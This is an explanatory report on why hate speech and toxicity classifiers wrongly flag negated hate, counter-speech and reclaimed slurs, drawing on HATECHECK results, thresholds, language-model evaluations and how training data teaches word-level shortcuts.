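# Negated hate, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs: why content classifiers misread them

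## What do hate speech classifiers do, and which harmless posts resemble hate?

A hate speech classifier is software that gives a text a label or a score for hatefulness. Social media companies, news sites and chatbot makers run such software because people write far more than moderators could read. Some of its mistakes follow a pattern. Here are one hateful sentence and three harmless ones that share words with it, where [GROUP] stands for any group of people and [SLUR] for an insulting name for them:

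- "[GROUP] are scum, every last [SLUR] of them."
- "[GROUP] are not scum."
- "Someone wrote '[GROUP] are scum' under my sister's photo, and it made me sick."
- "Happy birthday to my favourite [SLUR]," from one member of the group to another.

"[GROUP] are not scum" is negated hate, a harmless statement made by negating a hateful one. The complaint about the photo is counter-speech, which answers or condemns hateful speech. It repeats the abuse only to talk about it, which philosophers of language call "mention" rather than "use". The birthday greeting contains a reclaimed slur, a slur used without contempt to express pride or closeness, typically by members of the group it targets (the in-group). From someone outside that group (the out-group), the same greeting could well be an insult.

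For *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several said that classifiers misread counter-speech. One described people quoting someone to call that person out, "but that will get picked up by the system".

Whether a flag is a mistake depends on what the classifier is meant to find. Röttger and colleagues use a definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Their protected groups are defined by age, disability, gender identity, family status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex or sexual orientation. "Artists are parasites to our society" is therefore abuse but not hate speech, because artists are defined by their profession. Platforms' definitions differ slightly. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which applies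 to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, also protects people on the basis of caste and serious disease, and it covers attacks on people rather than on concepts or institutions.

Many tools score something broader, called toxicity. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service scores "identity attack" separately. Toxicity and hate speech only partly overlap. A stream of swearing at a stranger is toxic but usually not hateful, while a polite paragraph arguing that some group is worth less than others is hateful and may score low for toxicity. Some readers find reclaimed slurs rude even when nobody is under attack, so a high toxicity score for one is not clearly wrong by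 the tool's definition, but a platform makes an error if it treats that score as a measure of hate.

### From a post to a decision

The reply "Statements like '[GROUP] are scum' are deeply hurtful" follows one of the patterns in *HATECHECK*. The platform passes the text to a classifier, which typically returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of several categories. Suppose the number for hate is 0.92. This estimates how likely the text is to belong in that category, not how vicious it is. The score alone does not affect the post. The operator has chosen a threshold above which text is flagged, and 0.92 would exceed most thresholds that anyone would pick.

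Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and another system that then determines whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer. According to Meta's *Taking action*, the company often demotes content that does not quite break its rules, so a misread post can stay up but reach fewer people.

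Operators also differ in how much they leave to software. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial services, describes sites where a moderator decides with the score as a guide, sites where moderators see only posts that score close to the threshold, and sites that rely on the threshold alone. Jigsaw advises its customers against full automation. Sending moderators only the posts near the threshold is a sensible way to save labour, but it protects only those posts. Our reply, which scored 0.92, could be removed without anyone having looked at it.

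### Types of classifier

At least six kinds of system are in use in 2026. The simplest is a word list, which the program uses to flag any post containing a listed slur. Word lists are fast, cheap and easy to inspect, but they can't distinguish the birthday greeting from an insult because they only detect whether the word is present. They are still in use, and Meta's *Transparency Center* includes a page on how the company creates and uses slur lists for particular markets.

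A linear model over word counts replaces the list with weights. It learns them from posts that people have labelled, giving positive weights to words typical of hateful posts and negative weights to words typical of harmless ones. For a new post, it adds the weights of the words to a constant and turns the sum *s* into a score with the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose the weights are 2.5 for "scum", 0.8 for the group's name and −0.2 for "not", and the constant is −1.5 (all invented numbers). "[GROUP] are scum" then has a sum of 1.8 and a score of 0.86, and "[GROUP] are not scum" has a sum of 1.6 and a score of 0.83. Giving "not" a much lower weight would not solve the problem, because it would also lower the score of hateful posts such as "[GROUP] lives do not matter". Word lists and linear models are both lexical classifiers: they score the words in a text without representing how they are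 combined. Researchers now use linear models largely as a point of comparison, as in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), which compares one with several newer designs.

A neural classifier computes a representation of each word from the words around it. The usual kind is a fine-tuned transformer. The best-known starting point is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its developers trained it to fill in missing words in ordinary text, and other people train it further on posts labelled hateful or harmless. Such a model can, in principle, represent the fact that "not" applies to "scum". Whether it learns to do so depends on the labelled posts, and many such models fail controlled tests of this ability. However, *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) finds that BERT and its relatives are still dominant on ordinary benchmarks.

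A scoring service is more a way of selling a classifier than a separate type of classifier. The customer sends a text over the internet and receives scores, usually without learning much about the model that produced them. Of the five companies whose services Hartmann and colleagues audited, only Amazon disclosed what type of model it used (a relative of BERT). One such service, Perspective API, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. Jigsaw is now retiring it, which Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, treat as one sign of a broader move towards language models.

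The successors include guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to judge texts against a written content policy. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels a text safe or unsafe and gives a category from a list of 14, one of which is hate. Google's ShieldGemma takes the policy and the text together and returns the probability that the text violates the policy; the usual threshold is 0.5. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, gives only yes-or-no answers without a category, so an operator cannot tell whether it flagged a post for hate or for something else. The wording of the policy also matters. Llama Guard's hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, and Chance and Chang point out that this definition, read faithfully, excludes in-group uses of a slur. ShieldGemma's hate policy, by contrast, explicitly names racial slurs.

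An operator can also skip the specialised model and put the policy into a prompt for a general language model such as GPT or Claude. Bethencourt, Connors and Schirch (2025), in *Tending to the Digital Commons*, distinguish zero-shot prompts, which contain only the question, from few-shot prompts, which add some labelled examples. With either kind, the operator can change the rules by editing a paragraph instead of collecting data and retraining. Researchers now test general models too. Of the 14 existing detectors that *PersonaHate* (2026) compares with its own, nine are general language models, three are fine-tuned transformers and two are moderation tools. Platforms are also handing more content review to AI. At Meta, AI already did half of it by June 2026, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*.

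### Errors and thresholds

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags as hateful, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. A false negative is a hateful text it misses. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The invented counts below are for 10,000 posts, of which 200 are hateful and 9,800 are harmless. Hate is also a small share of real content.

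| Threshold | Hateful posts flagged | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | False positive rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 | 20 | 490 | 5.0% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 150 | 50 | 147 | 1.5% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0.2% | 83% |

At a threshold of 0.5 the false positive rate looks modest, yet wrong flags outnumber right ones by more than two to one because there are so many harmless posts. Platforms tend to publish precision, the share of flags that are correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the middle of the year. Those are averages across all of Meta's policies, so they are weak evidence about hate speech. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook in a quarter but on fewer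 than ten million for violence and incitement, so precision for one is a poor guide to precision for the other.

Real services make this trade-off very differently. Hartmann and colleagues found in 2024 that, on 50,000 online comments, half of them toxic, Google's Natural Language service flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones and missed 1.8% of the toxic ones, while Perspective API flagged 3.3% and missed 20.9%. Sometimes a classifier misses hate mainly because its threshold is too high. On a partly machine-written set in which the hate is implied, Perspective API missed 75.4% of the hateful statements. Yet it scored a randomly chosen hateful statement above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

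But adjusting the threshold may do very little to protect harmless posts that resemble hate. If, for example, 40 of the 9,800 harmless posts in the table quoted abuse to condemn it, and all 20 false positives at the 0.9 threshold were among them, the false positive rate would be 0.2% overall but 50% for those 40 posts. And if a reply scores as high as the post it quotes, any threshold that flags the post will also flag the reply.

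Researchers write functional tests to find failures like this, which an average over thousands of ordinary posts will not reveal. Each test is a set of short texts that checks one specific ability of a classifier. *HATECHECK* has 29 such tests, 18 made up of hateful texts and 11 of harmless ones. Every harmless text was made by changing as little as possible in a hateful one.

Measuring error rates also requires people to agree on which texts are hateful. Two annotators who each label 90% of posts harmless at random will still agree on 82% of them, so researchers correct for chance with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which are 0 at chance level and 1 at full agreement. Five trained annotators labelled each text in *HATECHECK*, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. This is unusually high because Röttger and colleagues chose to write only clear cases.

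### What a classifier would need to know

To classify negated hate correctly, a classifier has to work out which words the "not" or "no" applies to and what the sentence claims as a result. The sentence itself contains all the information needed to do this. For example, "No [GROUP] deserves to die" is harmless almost regardless of who posts it.

Recognising counter-speech requires knowing the speaker's stance towards the words they repeat. The text often shows this through quotation marks or a judgement such as "deeply hurtful". But people also repost abuse and add just "Unbelievable", and then the stance may be clear only from the thread or from what the person usually posts.

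Whether a slur is reclaimed depends on who is speaking and to whom, and a short post often includes neither fact. Annotators of the dataset that Chance and Chang use were asked to assume that the author belongs to the group before labeling how the slur is used. A platform's classifier cannot rely on that assumption. Meta allows people to apply slurs to themselves, use them in an empowering way, or quote hateful language to condemn it, but only if their intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta reserves the right to remove the post.

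## How often do classifiers fail on these cases in controlled tests?

Much of the evidence on how classifiers handle negated hate, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs comes from *HATECHECK* or from test suites modelled on it. To design it, Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 people from 16 non-governmental organisations, most of which monitor online hate and report it to platforms. Few interviewees had technical training, but most had experienced online hate. The researchers asked them, among other things, about the kinds of content that moderation systems get wrong. From the answers and earlier research, they listed 59 abilities to test and kept 29. They dropped any ability that takes more than a single English text to test, and any, such as handling humour, where people disagree about what counts as hateful.

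Most of the cases come from 460 templates, such as "I hate [GROUP]", which Röttger and colleagues filled with slurs or with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For 22 of the original 3,901 cases, fewer than four of the five annotators chose the intended label, so they removed those cases and all others built from the same templates. That left 3,728 cases, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 harmless, averaging about nine words. The mistakes classifiers make on *HATECHECK* are therefore on sentences that trained readers find easy to label.

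Four of the 29 tests cover these kinds of speech. One has 133 cases of negated hate. Two cover counter-speech, with 173 cases that quote the abuse and 141 that refer to it without quotation marks, such as "You have to stop calling [GROUP] disgusting". The fourth has 81 cases of reclaimed slurs, such as "I'm the freshest [SLUR] in the room". The results below give accuracy, the share of cases that a classifier labelled correctly. Every case in these four tests is harmless, so every error is a false positive.

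### The first results

Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers around the end of 2020. Two were copies of BERT, one fine-tuned on about 25,000 labelled tweets and the other on about 100,000. The other two were commercial services: Perspective API, whose "identity attack" score they used with a threshold of 0.5, and SiftNinja, from the moderation company Two Hat.

| Accuracy (%) | Cases | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
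|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hate | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 141 | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| All harmless cases | 1,165 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| All hateful cases | 2,563 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

SiftNinja flagged hardly anything, which is why it appears to be the only one of the four that could handle negation. It found 9.0% of the hateful cases, including 4.5% of direct threats and none of the sentences like "[GROUP] are disgusting". A program that called every text harmless would score 100% in the first five rows of the table. Slurs were the only thing SiftNinja flagged often. It flagged half of the hateful sentences that contained one and 81.5% of the reclaimed uses. A word list would behave in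 roughly the same way, although the two tests contain different mixes of slurs.

Comparing the result on negated hate with the result of another test gives a fairer reading. That test contains hateful sentences with a negation in them, such as "[GROUP] lives do not matter". A classifier that took account of negation would flag these sentences but not negated hate.

| Share flagged (%) | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
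|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: "No [GROUP] deserves to die" | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 3.8 |
| Hateful: "[GROUP] lives do not matter" | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |

None of the four did this. Three flagged the two kinds of sentence at almost the same rate, and the BERT model trained on more tweets flagged the harmless kind considerably more often than the other. The comparison is a little harsh because the harmless sentences contain the more violent words, but the test is about how classifiers handle violent words under a negation.

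Two classifiers can also get the same low score for different reasons. The BERT model trained on 25,000 tweets flagged 79.4% of neutral sentences such as "I live with two [GROUP]". Its failure on negated hate is therefore weak evidence that it misreads negation, since it flagged most sentences that named one of these groups. Group names alone cannot explain why Perspective API labelled 84.1% of the neutral sentences correctly, but only 54.0% of positive ones such as "I love [GROUP]" and 3.8% of negated hate.

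On reclaimed slurs, the BERT model trained on 25,000 tweets was right about 17 of the 19 uses of the n-word and wrong about all 32 uses of two anti-gay slurs. A model's average accuracy on reclaimed slurs therefore depends heavily on which slurs the testers chose. The other BERT model has the same architecture but was wrong about every reclaimed use of the n-word, so the difference must come from the tweets and labels that each model learned from.

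### Small language models

These figures describe fine-tuned models of a 2018 design and commercial services from six years ago. Researchers have since run *HATECHECK* on language models prompted with the question and found a different pattern of errors.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three open models with a range of hate speech definitions: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), Mistral with 7 billion, and Flan-T5 XL. Its appendix gives a "relative average" error for each test, which is the share of cases a model got wrong, averaged over the definitions. Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology test more models. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026) tested Llama 3 again, along with Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), under seven definitions.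 *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Bateni, 2026) averaged the results of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters over 36 combinations of model, definition and prompt.

| Accuracy (%) | Llama 3 (Melis and colleagues) | Mistral (Melis and colleagues) | Flan-T5 XL (Melis and colleagues) | Llama 3, lowest and highest of seven definitions (Dragomir) | Three small models, mean (Bateni) |
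|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hate | 63 | 92 | 78 | 49–69 | 79 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 6 | 23 | 15 | 3–34 | 39 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 20 | 58 | 31 | 13–33 | 43 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 29 | 95 | 52 | 38–65 | 64 |
| Hateful use of slurs | 95 | 61 | 82 | 85–98 | 89 |

Newer models classify negated hate much more accurately than older ones. Mistral labelled 92% of it correctly and also caught 91% of hateful sentences that contain a negation, so it did not score well just by rarely flagging text. Flan-T5 scored 78% and 83%, respectively. Llama 3 was the least accurate of the three on negated hate, but it still labelled far more of it correctly than any 2020 classifier that flagged more than a handful of texts.

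Three language models did worse than two older, much smaller BERT models on counter-speech that quotes hate, such as "Statements like '[GROUP] are scum' are deeply hurtful". Llama 3 got 94% of these cases wrong, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%, compared with 73% and 67% for the BERT models.

The three models' results on reclaimed slurs varied widely. Mistral classified 95% of the reclaimed uses correctly, partly because it was lenient towards slurs in general. It did distinguish between the two kinds of use, though cautiously, flagging 61% of the hateful uses and 5% of the reclaimed ones. Llama 3 flagged 95% of the hateful uses and 71% of the reclaimed ones.

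In Dragomir's tests, Llama 3 was right on only 16% of the quoting cases when given a definition modelled on Meta's policy, which makes an exception for condemnation and reporting. The best definition, modelled on Reddit's policy, raised that to 34%. These results suggest that the errors don't arise only because the prompts lack an exception for condemning hate. Llama 3's accuracy over the whole suite stayed between 84% and 86% whichever definition it received, so anyone who looked only at the overall figure would have missed both the problem and the partial improvement.

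Dragomir also counted the cases that a model got wrong under all seven definitions. Llama 3 had 355, including 195 of the 314 counter-speech cases, 34 of the 133 cases of negated hate and 25 of the 81 reclaimed slurs. Qwen had 228, including 135 counter-speech cases. Qwen's best result on quoting cases was 47%, under a definition that requires explicit endorsement of harm, exclusion or a negative judgement. Under that definition it missed 183 hateful cases, compared with 89 under the one modelled on Reddit's policy.

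A bachelor's thesis is limited evidence on its own, but Melis and colleagues found the same weakness in Llama 3 using differently worded definitions, so the wording of one prompt probably doesn't explain the result.

### Models of late 2026

All the models in that table are small and now old. The best evidence on current models comes from *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026). Wang and Song ran *HATECHECK* in September 2026 on four models from Chinese providers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful cases and its accuracy on harmless ones. A program that gives every text the same label scores 50% on this measure, so a classifier like SiftNinja would score poorly.

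The four models scored between 95.3% and 96.6%, a large improvement on the older results. On the same measure, those results work out to 48% for SiftNinja, 56% and 57% for the two BERT models, and 69% for Perspective API. Dragomir's figures work out to between 76% and 81% for Llama 3 and between 80% and 85% for Qwen, depending on the definition.

The improvement probably extends to counter-speech, although Wang and Song do not publish a full table by test. MiniMax, the weakest of the four models overall, correctly labelled 146 of the 173 cases that quote hate speech, compared with 27 for Perspective API in 2020. In some of MiniMax's errors, the reason it gave identified the abuse as a quotation but still cited the derogatory phrase as a problem. DeepSeek's overall balanced accuracy of 96.6% allows at most about 80 errors on harmless cases. Even if all of these were on counter-speech, DeepSeek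 would still have labelled about three quarters of the 314 counter-speech cases correctly.

A high overall score doesn't show that a model handles reclaimed slurs well, because the test includes so few of them. A model that flagged all 81 reclaimed slurs and made no other mistakes would have a balanced accuracy of 96.5%, the same as GLM's. GLM did make other mistakes, so it must have got some reclaimed slurs right. But eight of its 13 errors on harmless texts about Black people were on reclaimed slurs. The suite has only 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word, so GLM apparently got about four in ten of them wrong.

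Some of the remaining errors may result from how *HATECHECK* defines hate speech. All four models misclassified the same 26 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. Of these, 24 attack individuals or targets that are not protected groups, for example "You are human garbage", which *HATECHECK* does not count as hate speech. A platform that also bans personal abuse would be right to flag them.

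Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group named. Their main finding was that Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women at a rate 8.3 percentage points above its average for the same sentences about the other six groups, while the gap for DeepSeek was 4.4 points. One of the BERT models from 2020 had a much larger gap of the same kind. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

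The errors would also be hard to catch by sending low-confidence cases to a moderator, because MiniMax gave a confidence of 0.9 or more for 84% of the cases it got wrong.

Nobody appears to have published results broken down by test for the 2026 models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on representative samples of real posts. These samples are a better guide to overall performance than invented sentences, but the paper gives no separate error rate for negated hate or counter-speech. The leading American models are unlikely to do much worse on negation than the four that Wang and Song tested. There is too little evidence to guess how they would do on reclaimed slurs.

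### Other languages

*MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to ten more languages, with 36,582 cases in all. Native speakers with experience of hate speech research based the cases on the English ones, adapting them where a literal translation would have sounded wrong. The multilingual suite covers negated hate and counter-speech but not reclaimed slurs, because most of the ten languages have no direct equivalent of the English examples.

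The researchers fine-tuned a multilingual model related to BERT on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts, then tested it. The table gives its accuracy, rounded down to whole percentages, with results for hateful sentences that contain a negation in the last column.

| Language | Negated hate | Counter-speech that quotes hate | Counter-speech that refers to hate | Hate phrased with a negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
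| Arabic | 17 | 10 | 9 | 89 |
| Dutch | 33 | 47 | 32 | 67 |
| French | 27 | 22 | 18 | 72 |
| German | 28 | 31 | 34 | 70 |
| Hindi | 10 | 17 | 13 | 87 |
| Italian | 33 | 37 | 31 | 72 |
| Mandarin | 43 | 43 | 45 | 72 |
| Polish | 35 | 61 | 44 | 65 |
| Portuguese | 19 | 22 | 24 | 82 |
| Spanish | 35 | 40 | 64 | 67 |

The model's accuracy on negated hate is below 50% in every language. In Polish, it flagged 65% of the harmless sentences and 65% of the hateful ones, so it did not distinguish them at all. Its accuracy on negated hate is higher in Polish than in Hindi only because it flagged more sentences of both kinds in Hindi (90% of the harmless ones and 88% of the hateful ones). It flagged hateful sentences noticeably more often than harmless ones only in Mandarin and a few other languages.

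Ordinary testing would have missed this. The model had a macro F1 of 84.7 out of 100 on Spanish posts kept out of its training data, but only 69.5 on the Spanish test cases. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of relevant texts found, and macro F1 averages it over the two labels.) Perspective API did worse than the model in German, Italian and Portuguese, the three languages where a comparison was possible.

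That model is an older type, and the progress in English may well have carried over to other large languages, but there is reason to doubt that it has for smaller ones. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies the same method to Southeast Asian languages, including Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Malay and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Fine-tuning raised scores on counter-speech in these five, but several model families still often scored below chance. Negation also remained difficult.

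### What the tests leave out

These percentages describe short invented sentences, so they don't estimate how often a platform wrongly removes counter-speech. People on a platform also write long replies, share screenshots and answer abuse with sarcasm. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score shows only the absence of one particular weakness. A failure is more informative, because if a model flags "You have to stop calling [GROUP] disgusting", there is little reason to trust it with anything subtler.

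The test of negated hate also provides less evidence than 133 separate cases would. Its 133 cases match what 19 templates with seven group names each would produce. A model that misreads one template for every group loses about five percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two models may come down to one template.

Templates can also inflate scores. Bateni added labelled examples to the prompt, choosing those most similar to the sentence being classified. This raised the macro F1 of Llama 3.2 from 80.2 to 94.3. But the examples came from *HATECHECK* itself. For "I hate women", the nearest ones were "I despise women" and "Let me be clear: I don't hate women", which almost reveal the answer. Bateni cautions that the gain may not apply to other data. The method also affects the averages reported above, since nine of the 36 combinations used it. Training a classifier on *HATECHECK*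 cases creates a similar problem.

A more basic limit is that the tests include only cases that are clear without context. "I'm the freshest [SLUR] in the room" is in the first person, which suggests that the speaker belongs to the group. The suite could not include a birthday greeting to "my favourite [SLUR]", because its label would depend on who sent it, or a repost of abuse with the single word "Unbelievable". The tests therefore cover nearly all of the problem of negated hate and a good part of counter-speech, but perhaps only a small part of reclaimed use. Even a perfect score on the 81 reclaimed-slur cases would not show what a model does when the speaker's identity is unknown, a problem that studies devoted to reclaimed slurs have to deal with directly.

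The test answers may also have been in a model's training data. *HATECHECK* and its labels have been online for years, and companies rarely disclose what data they train on. Melis and colleagues suspect such a leak in Llama 3, because it did best on the suite when the prompt contained no definition. This is weak evidence, since a model that had memorised the labels would be very unlikely to get 94% of the quoting cases wrong, though its training data may have included the sentences without their labels.

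Memorisation is a greater concern for the 2026 models, whose scores are close to perfect. Wang and Song report no check for it, but one of their results counts against simple memorisation in Hy4. When only the group name changed, Hy4 gave inconsistent labels on 10.5% of the hateful templates, which would be unexpected if it were reproducing memorised answers. The figure for MiniMax was 0.9%, which is little evidence against memorisation.

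Finally, the suite is fixed, while usage changes. Some slurs become more acceptable within a group over time, and some harmless words become insults, as "gammon" did in British politics. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) examined whether models that do well on fixed tests also cope with such change. They ranked 20 models on *HATECHECK* and two other tasks. One used a Singaporean dataset of Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The other used 341 pairs of sentences in which one version contains a newly coined word or a word with a new meaning.

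The correlation between a model's rank on *HATECHECK* and its rank on the Reddit posts was −0.27, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. For the new words it was −0.07. Because the study covered only 20 models, the 90% intervals are wide, from −0.59 to 0.13 for the Reddit posts and from −0.44 to 0.32 for the new words. The study therefore does not show that models with high *HATECHECK* scores perform worse when language changes. But it does make a strong positive relation unlikely, which is enough to rule out using *HATECHECK* to choose a model for next year's slang.

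It is less certain whether change over time is the reason. The Reddit posts differ from *HATECHECK* in many other ways, including that real people wrote them and where those people live. Di Bonaventura and colleagues also point out that most models were worse at detecting hateful posts from 2022 than those from 2017. GPT-4o, the best of them, fell from an F1 of 0.76 on the hateful label to 0.60. But the mix of posts changed too. One small model found no hateful posts in any year, and its scores on the harmless label imply that harmless posts rose from about 50% of the sample in 2017 to 71% in 2022. F1 on the hateful label tends to fall when hateful posts become rarer, even if the classifier and the language stay the same.

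## Why do classifiers react to words instead of what is said with them?

Negated hate, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs all share words with real hate, and most training data does little to teach a classifier how those words are being used. During training, a classifier learns whatever features separate the posts labelled hateful from the rest. If individual words separate them well enough, the classifier makes few errors from which it could learn subtler distinctions.

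### How the data ties words to labels

Less than 3% of tweets are hateful, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), so a researcher who wanted 3,000 hateful tweets from a random sample would have to pay people to read more than 100,000. Searching for slurs and group names is much cheaper. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets and found that 73 used keyword searches, the most common method. Seven used scores from an existing model, such as Perspective API, to choose posts, which can pass that model's blind spots on to classifiers trained on those posts.

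Searching for slurs returns an unusual sample of language. One widely used collection from 2017 began with 1,000 terms from Hatebase, an online database of hate terms. Crowd workers labelled only 4,163 of the collection's 24,783 tweets as neither hateful nor offensive, according to Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Röttger and colleagues trained one of their two BERT models on this collection. Only 6% of the tweets are labelled "hate speech", but a word can become a signal of hate even if most posts containing it are not hateful, as long as it is more common in hateful posts than in others.

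The linear model described earlier adds up word weights. Suppose training has given it a constant of −2 and weights of 1.2 for the group's name, 2.5 for "disgusting", −0.3 for "stop" and zero for every other word (all invented numbers).

| Text | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "[GROUP] are disgusting" | −2 + 1.2 + 2.5 = 1.7 | 0.85 |
| "You have to stop calling [GROUP] disgusting" | −2 + 1.2 + 2.5 − 0.3 = 1.4 | 0.80 |
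| "I had lunch with two [GROUP]" | −2 + 1.2 = −0.8 | 0.31 |

During training, the program compares each post's score *p* with its label *y*, which is 1 for hateful and 0 for harmless, and changes the weight of every word in the post in proportion to *y* − *p*. Hateful posts raise the weights of their words and harmless posts lower them. When these changes cancel out, the weights settle, and the average score of the training posts that contain a given word equals the share of those posts that are hateful.

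Suppose 1,000 training posts contain "disgusting", and 840 are attacks like the first sentence while 160 are objections like the second. The model's average score for these posts is then 0.84, as the rule requires, and training stops adjusting the word's weight. "Stop" keeps a weight near zero because attacks contain it too, as in "Stop letting them in".

At a threshold of 0.5, this model flags all 1,000 posts and classifies 84% of them correctly. Researchers normally test a model on posts they held out from the same collection. Those posts have roughly the same mix, so the model also classifies about 84% of them correctly, even though it misreads every objection.

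Results on other data are worse. The *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), a report on a hate speech detection competition, notes that the best models for keyword-sampled datasets do substantially worse on data sampled with different keywords. *HateDay* (2024) tested public models on 240,000 tweets representing one day on Twitter, in eight languages and four countries, and found that they performed far worse than on standard academic datasets. Keywords are probably only part of the reason. *HateDay* also attributes the gap to the models' difficulty in telling hateful posts from merely offensive ones, and to academic datasets' focus on different target groups from those that people actually attack.

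### Why a transformer learns the same shortcut

A transformer such as BERT can represent the difference between "[GROUP] are disgusting" and "You have to stop calling [GROUP] disgusting". But training changes a model only in response to its errors, and few errors remain once the model can predict nearly all the labels from individual words. What it learns about word order then depends on the few posts it mislabels this way.

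Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how much a model's robustness depends on such exceptions. Their tasks did not involve hate speech, but the problem has the same form. In the first task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. When two sentences in the training data share most of their words, one usually follows from the other, and only 727 of about 393,000 pairs clearly contradict this pattern. The researchers then tested models on pairs made to break the pattern, such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists".

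A BERT model trained from scratch got 49.9% of these right, about the same as guessing. The standard BERT, which was first trained on ordinary text (pretraining), got 62.5%. RoBERTa-large, a bigger model pretrained on ten times as much text, got 77.1%. Pretraining clearly helped, but only because the training data contained exceptions to the shortcut. When Tu and colleagues removed the pairs that most contradicted it, up to 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop.

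In the second task, a model predicts whether two questions mean the same thing. The exceptions are subtler, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The training data had 247 of them among 364,000 pairs, and pretraining did not help. BERT got 36.1% of the test pairs right with it and 40.6% without it. When the researchers trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, they soon reached 100% on the first task but struggled to reach 90% on the second.

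If the same holds for hate speech, a model should need a modest number of examples to learn that "stop calling [GROUP] disgusting" is harmless, but many more to learn the same about sarcastic replies. The results on *HATECHECK* fit this explanation. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that the four classifiers of 2020 handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but misread most reclaimed slurs. Training data contains many examples of people swearing for emphasis and far fewer of people using a slur with affection.

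Developers can also stop training too soon. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on the exceptions kept rising until about the tenth. Developers commonly stop when the held-out score stops improving, which leaves them with a model that relies on the shortcut more than it needs to.

### Group names

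*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) is still the clearest demonstration that training data causes the problem. It describes neural networks, of a type that predates the transformer, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since about a tenth of the comments were toxic, roughly six in ten comments containing the word were toxic. Early models gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. These comments were not collected by searching for slurs, so the shortcut can arise without keyword sampling, in ordinary data where people attack some groups often enough.

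Dixon and colleagues then kept the model's design the same but added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to its training data. The passages contained the affected group names, and nearly all were harmless. As a control, they trained other models with 4,620 randomly chosen passages added instead. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 77,000 sentences built from templates and 51 group names. The differences in false positive rate between group names shrank by 29% with the targeted passages and grew by 5% with the random ones. This is good evidence that the shortage of harmless examples caused at least part of the bias.

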